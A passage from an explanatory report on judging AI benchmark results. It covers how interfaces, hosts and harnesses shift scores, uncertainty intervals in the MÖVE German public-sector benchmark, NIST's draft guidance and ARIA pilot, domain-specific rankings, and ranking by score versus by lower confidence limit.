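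The interface through which software connects to a model can matter more than the prompt. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface instead of the standard one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark. A buyer whose software uses the standard interface may therefore get a worse system than the one the developer tested.

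Buyers of open models also have to choose a company to host them. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, and others cut answers short or set lower maximum lengths. One host never received the setting for how much reasoning to do, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Adding questions to the test won't remove these errors. A buyer should run its local test through the host it plans to use.

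Among independent testers, METR chooses a harness to suit each model, while Artificial Analysis uses the same one for every model. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness can tune the system to the test and make models harder to compare. A common harness avoids that but may understate what a model can do in its developer's own product.

### A benchmark for the German public sector

Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, provides a fuller example of good reporting. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on German-language work for public administration. They write that agencies often choose a model because of media coverage, or prefer a German one because they assume it will handle German better.

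Dalerci and colleagues calculate intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. For each model, they resample the items within every dataset, average the results across datasets and repeat this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of those averages. They then count the models whose intervals overlap the leader's and call them the top tier.

| Task | Range of scores | Typical width of interval | Neighbouring pairs with separate intervals | Models in the top tier |
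|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.46 to 0.78 | 0.015 | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Answering questions | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.028 | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Extracting topics | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.037 | 1 of 38 | 7 |
| Overall | 0.43 to 0.70 | 0.016 | 6 of 38 | 10 |

Mistral-Large-3 is the clear leader for summaries, while 16 models are candidates for answering questions. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that an agency can choose among those 16 by energy use or transparency without losing quality. The claim about quality goes too far, because a model 0.027 behind the leader would still be in the top tier, even though the interval for that gap would exclude zero, running from 0.007 to 0.047, even if the two scores were independent. The energy saving could still justify some loss of quality, since energy use per request varied by a factor of 63 across all the models.

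The size of the top tier also depends on how the benchmark weights its datasets. MÖVE gives every dataset equal weight so that its own small collections count as much as large public ones. If one dataset has 40 items and another has 800, and scores vary equally within each, their equally weighted average is only as precise as an average over about 152 items, because the small dataset contributes most of the error. Weighting by size would make the interval 57% narrower. When Dalerci and colleagues weighted by size, their intervals shrank by 56% to 68% and the top tier for answering questions fell from 16 models to four. But the benchmark then mostly measured performance on the public datasets, which are less like the agencies' work.

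The intervals don't cover the effect of choosing different datasets. When Dalerci and colleagues ranked models for question answering on public data alone, 16 of the 39 models moved by at least five places, and only six of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. An agency whose documents resemble neither kind of data could get yet another ranking.

The grader is another source of error that the intervals don't cover. MÖVE uses GPT-4o Mini to grade several aspects of the answers. When two other models graded the same sample, the graders' scores differed two to four times as much as repeated scores from one grader. GPT-4o Mini came first in the overall ranking. A check found no significant sign that the graders favoured their own answers, but it included only 40 answers from each, so it could have missed a small bias.

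Dalerci and colleagues also tried three prompts with 15 models on summaries of EU law. The rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.68, so the order was the same under two prompts for an average of about 84% of model pairs. Individual models moved by up to seven places, mostly in the middle of the table where scores were close. The team recommends reading the results as broad tiers because the evidence supports these better than exact ranks.

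### NIST's guidance and pilot tests

NIST's draft AI 800-2 offers voluntary advice on planning, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes and critiques the draft's recommendations. The draft advises evaluators to allow for the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. It also warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or test conditions, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item. This may be the most useful suggestion for buyers, because item results would let them make paired comparisons. NIST covers the statistical models for such data in AI 800-3.

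The Princeton researchers want NIST to ask for measures of reliability as well as accuracy. These would cover whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes, recognises when it is likely to fail and avoids serious harm. Suppose one agent always passes the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of passing each task. Both have the same average score, and after a single run of the test they would have the same ordinary confidence interval. If the test were run five times, the first agent would pass 70% of the tasks in all five runs, and the second only about 17%. A buyer could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail.

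The researchers ran 14 models through more than 500 benchmark tests and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call the findings preliminary and based on few benchmarks. They recommend running each task several times, rewording the prompts and reporting how severe the failures are. Those measurements would help the hospital more than a narrower interval around average accuracy, because its worst outcome is a rare, dangerous mistake.

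In its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) also tested chatbots with people in realistic use. The chatbots were for discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. NIST tested each with fixed prompts, with people trying to make it break its rules, and in field tests. In the field tests, people used the chatbot until they felt they had the information they needed, then rated its accuracy and said whether they would act on its advice.

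The example results differed by type of test. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, one meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts but 2.80 in field tests, while one television chatbot scored 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 4.29 in field tests. NIST warns that scores for different chatbots aren't comparable, because each had a different task. It also reports no intervals for the scores, and says it still has to develop measurement uncertainty. The meal planner's fixed test had only eight prompts, so another eight could change its score a lot. Deployers can't use these scores to choose a chatbot, but they can copy the design of the field tests.

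### Rankings for particular kinds of work

The model that leads an overall ranking may not lead for a particular kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. An engineering department that followed the overall index would pick GPT-6 Astra, which scores lower on the tests closest to the department's work.

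Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the organisation calculates separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the overall index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that field. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in the field. To get an interval, Epoch AI redraws the model's results at random with replacement. If there are only two results, half the redraws contain the same benchmark twice, so the interval is a poor guide to how the model would do on a third benchmark.

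In the running example, narrowing the comparison to one category makes it much less precise. Suppose 50 of the 400 questions concern medication, the hospital's main concern. The standard error of the gap between A and B is 1.73 points on all 400 questions but about 4.9 on those 50. The medication result is the better guide only if the true gap on medication typically differs from the overall gap by more than about 4.6 points. For smaller differences, the hospital would do better to rely on the overall result, or to average the two and give more weight to the overall one.

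Narrow categories also make the winner's curse worse. If ten equally good models were as correlated as A and B, the top score would be too high by an average of 1.8 points with 400 questions and 5.2 points with 50. A developer can exploit this by advertising whichever category is the one where its model happened to score highest.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method from researchers behind Arena, predicts a separate ranking for each prompt, the narrowest possible category. A router, software that sends each request to one of several models, can use these predictions to pick the model. Few prompts have enough votes for their own ranking, so the method has to learn from votes on other prompts and will work best for common kinds of request. A hospital with unusual requests should check the router's choices on a sample of its own requests, as it would for a single model.

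### Ranking by score or by lower limit

Most leaderboards with intervals rank models by score, but a cautious publisher could rank them by the lower limit of the interval. Suppose a new model joins A and B after answering only 50 questions, 43 of them correctly. The table's lower limits come from Wilson's interval. The last column adjusts each score towards a typical 80%, assuming that models' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points.

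| Model | Questions | Score | Lower limit | Score adjusted for prior evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 50 | 86% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| A | 400 | 84% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| B | 400 | 82% | 77.9% | 81.6% |

The newcomer ranks first by score, second by adjusted score and last by lower limit. Ranking by score favours models with few results, because their scores vary most and one can reach the top by luck. It also favours developers who test many private variants. Ranking by lower limit favours established models with many answers or votes, so a better newcomer may have to wait to overtake them.

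The adjusted score is the right guide for a buyer who wants the highest expected accuracy, provided the prior is reasonable. It ranks the newcomer above B, whereas a buyer using the lower limit would reject the newcomer mainly because it has had little testing. A hospital that must meet a minimum standard has more reason to use the lower limit.

### What the main publishers report

| Publisher | Main result | What the interval covers | What it leaves out |
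|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Time horizon of each agent on software tasks | Choice of tasks and variation between attempts | Choice of curve and errors in human times |
| Epoch AI, overall index | One capability score per model | How far benchmark scores stray from the fitted curve | Biases that raise a model's scores on every benchmark |
| Epoch AI, indices by field | Capability in mathematics, software or cybersecurity | Choice of benchmarks within the field and uncertainty about their difficulty | Much of the variation between benchmarks when a model has only two results |
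| Arena | Score from votes and a rank spread | Random variation in votes | Selection among private variants and some voter biases |
| Dalerci and colleagues (MÖVE) | Scores by task and a top tier | Choice of items within each dataset | Choice of datasets, grader and prompt |
| NIST (ARIA pilot) | Risk scores from fixed prompts, attacks and field tests | No interval yet | All measurement uncertainty |
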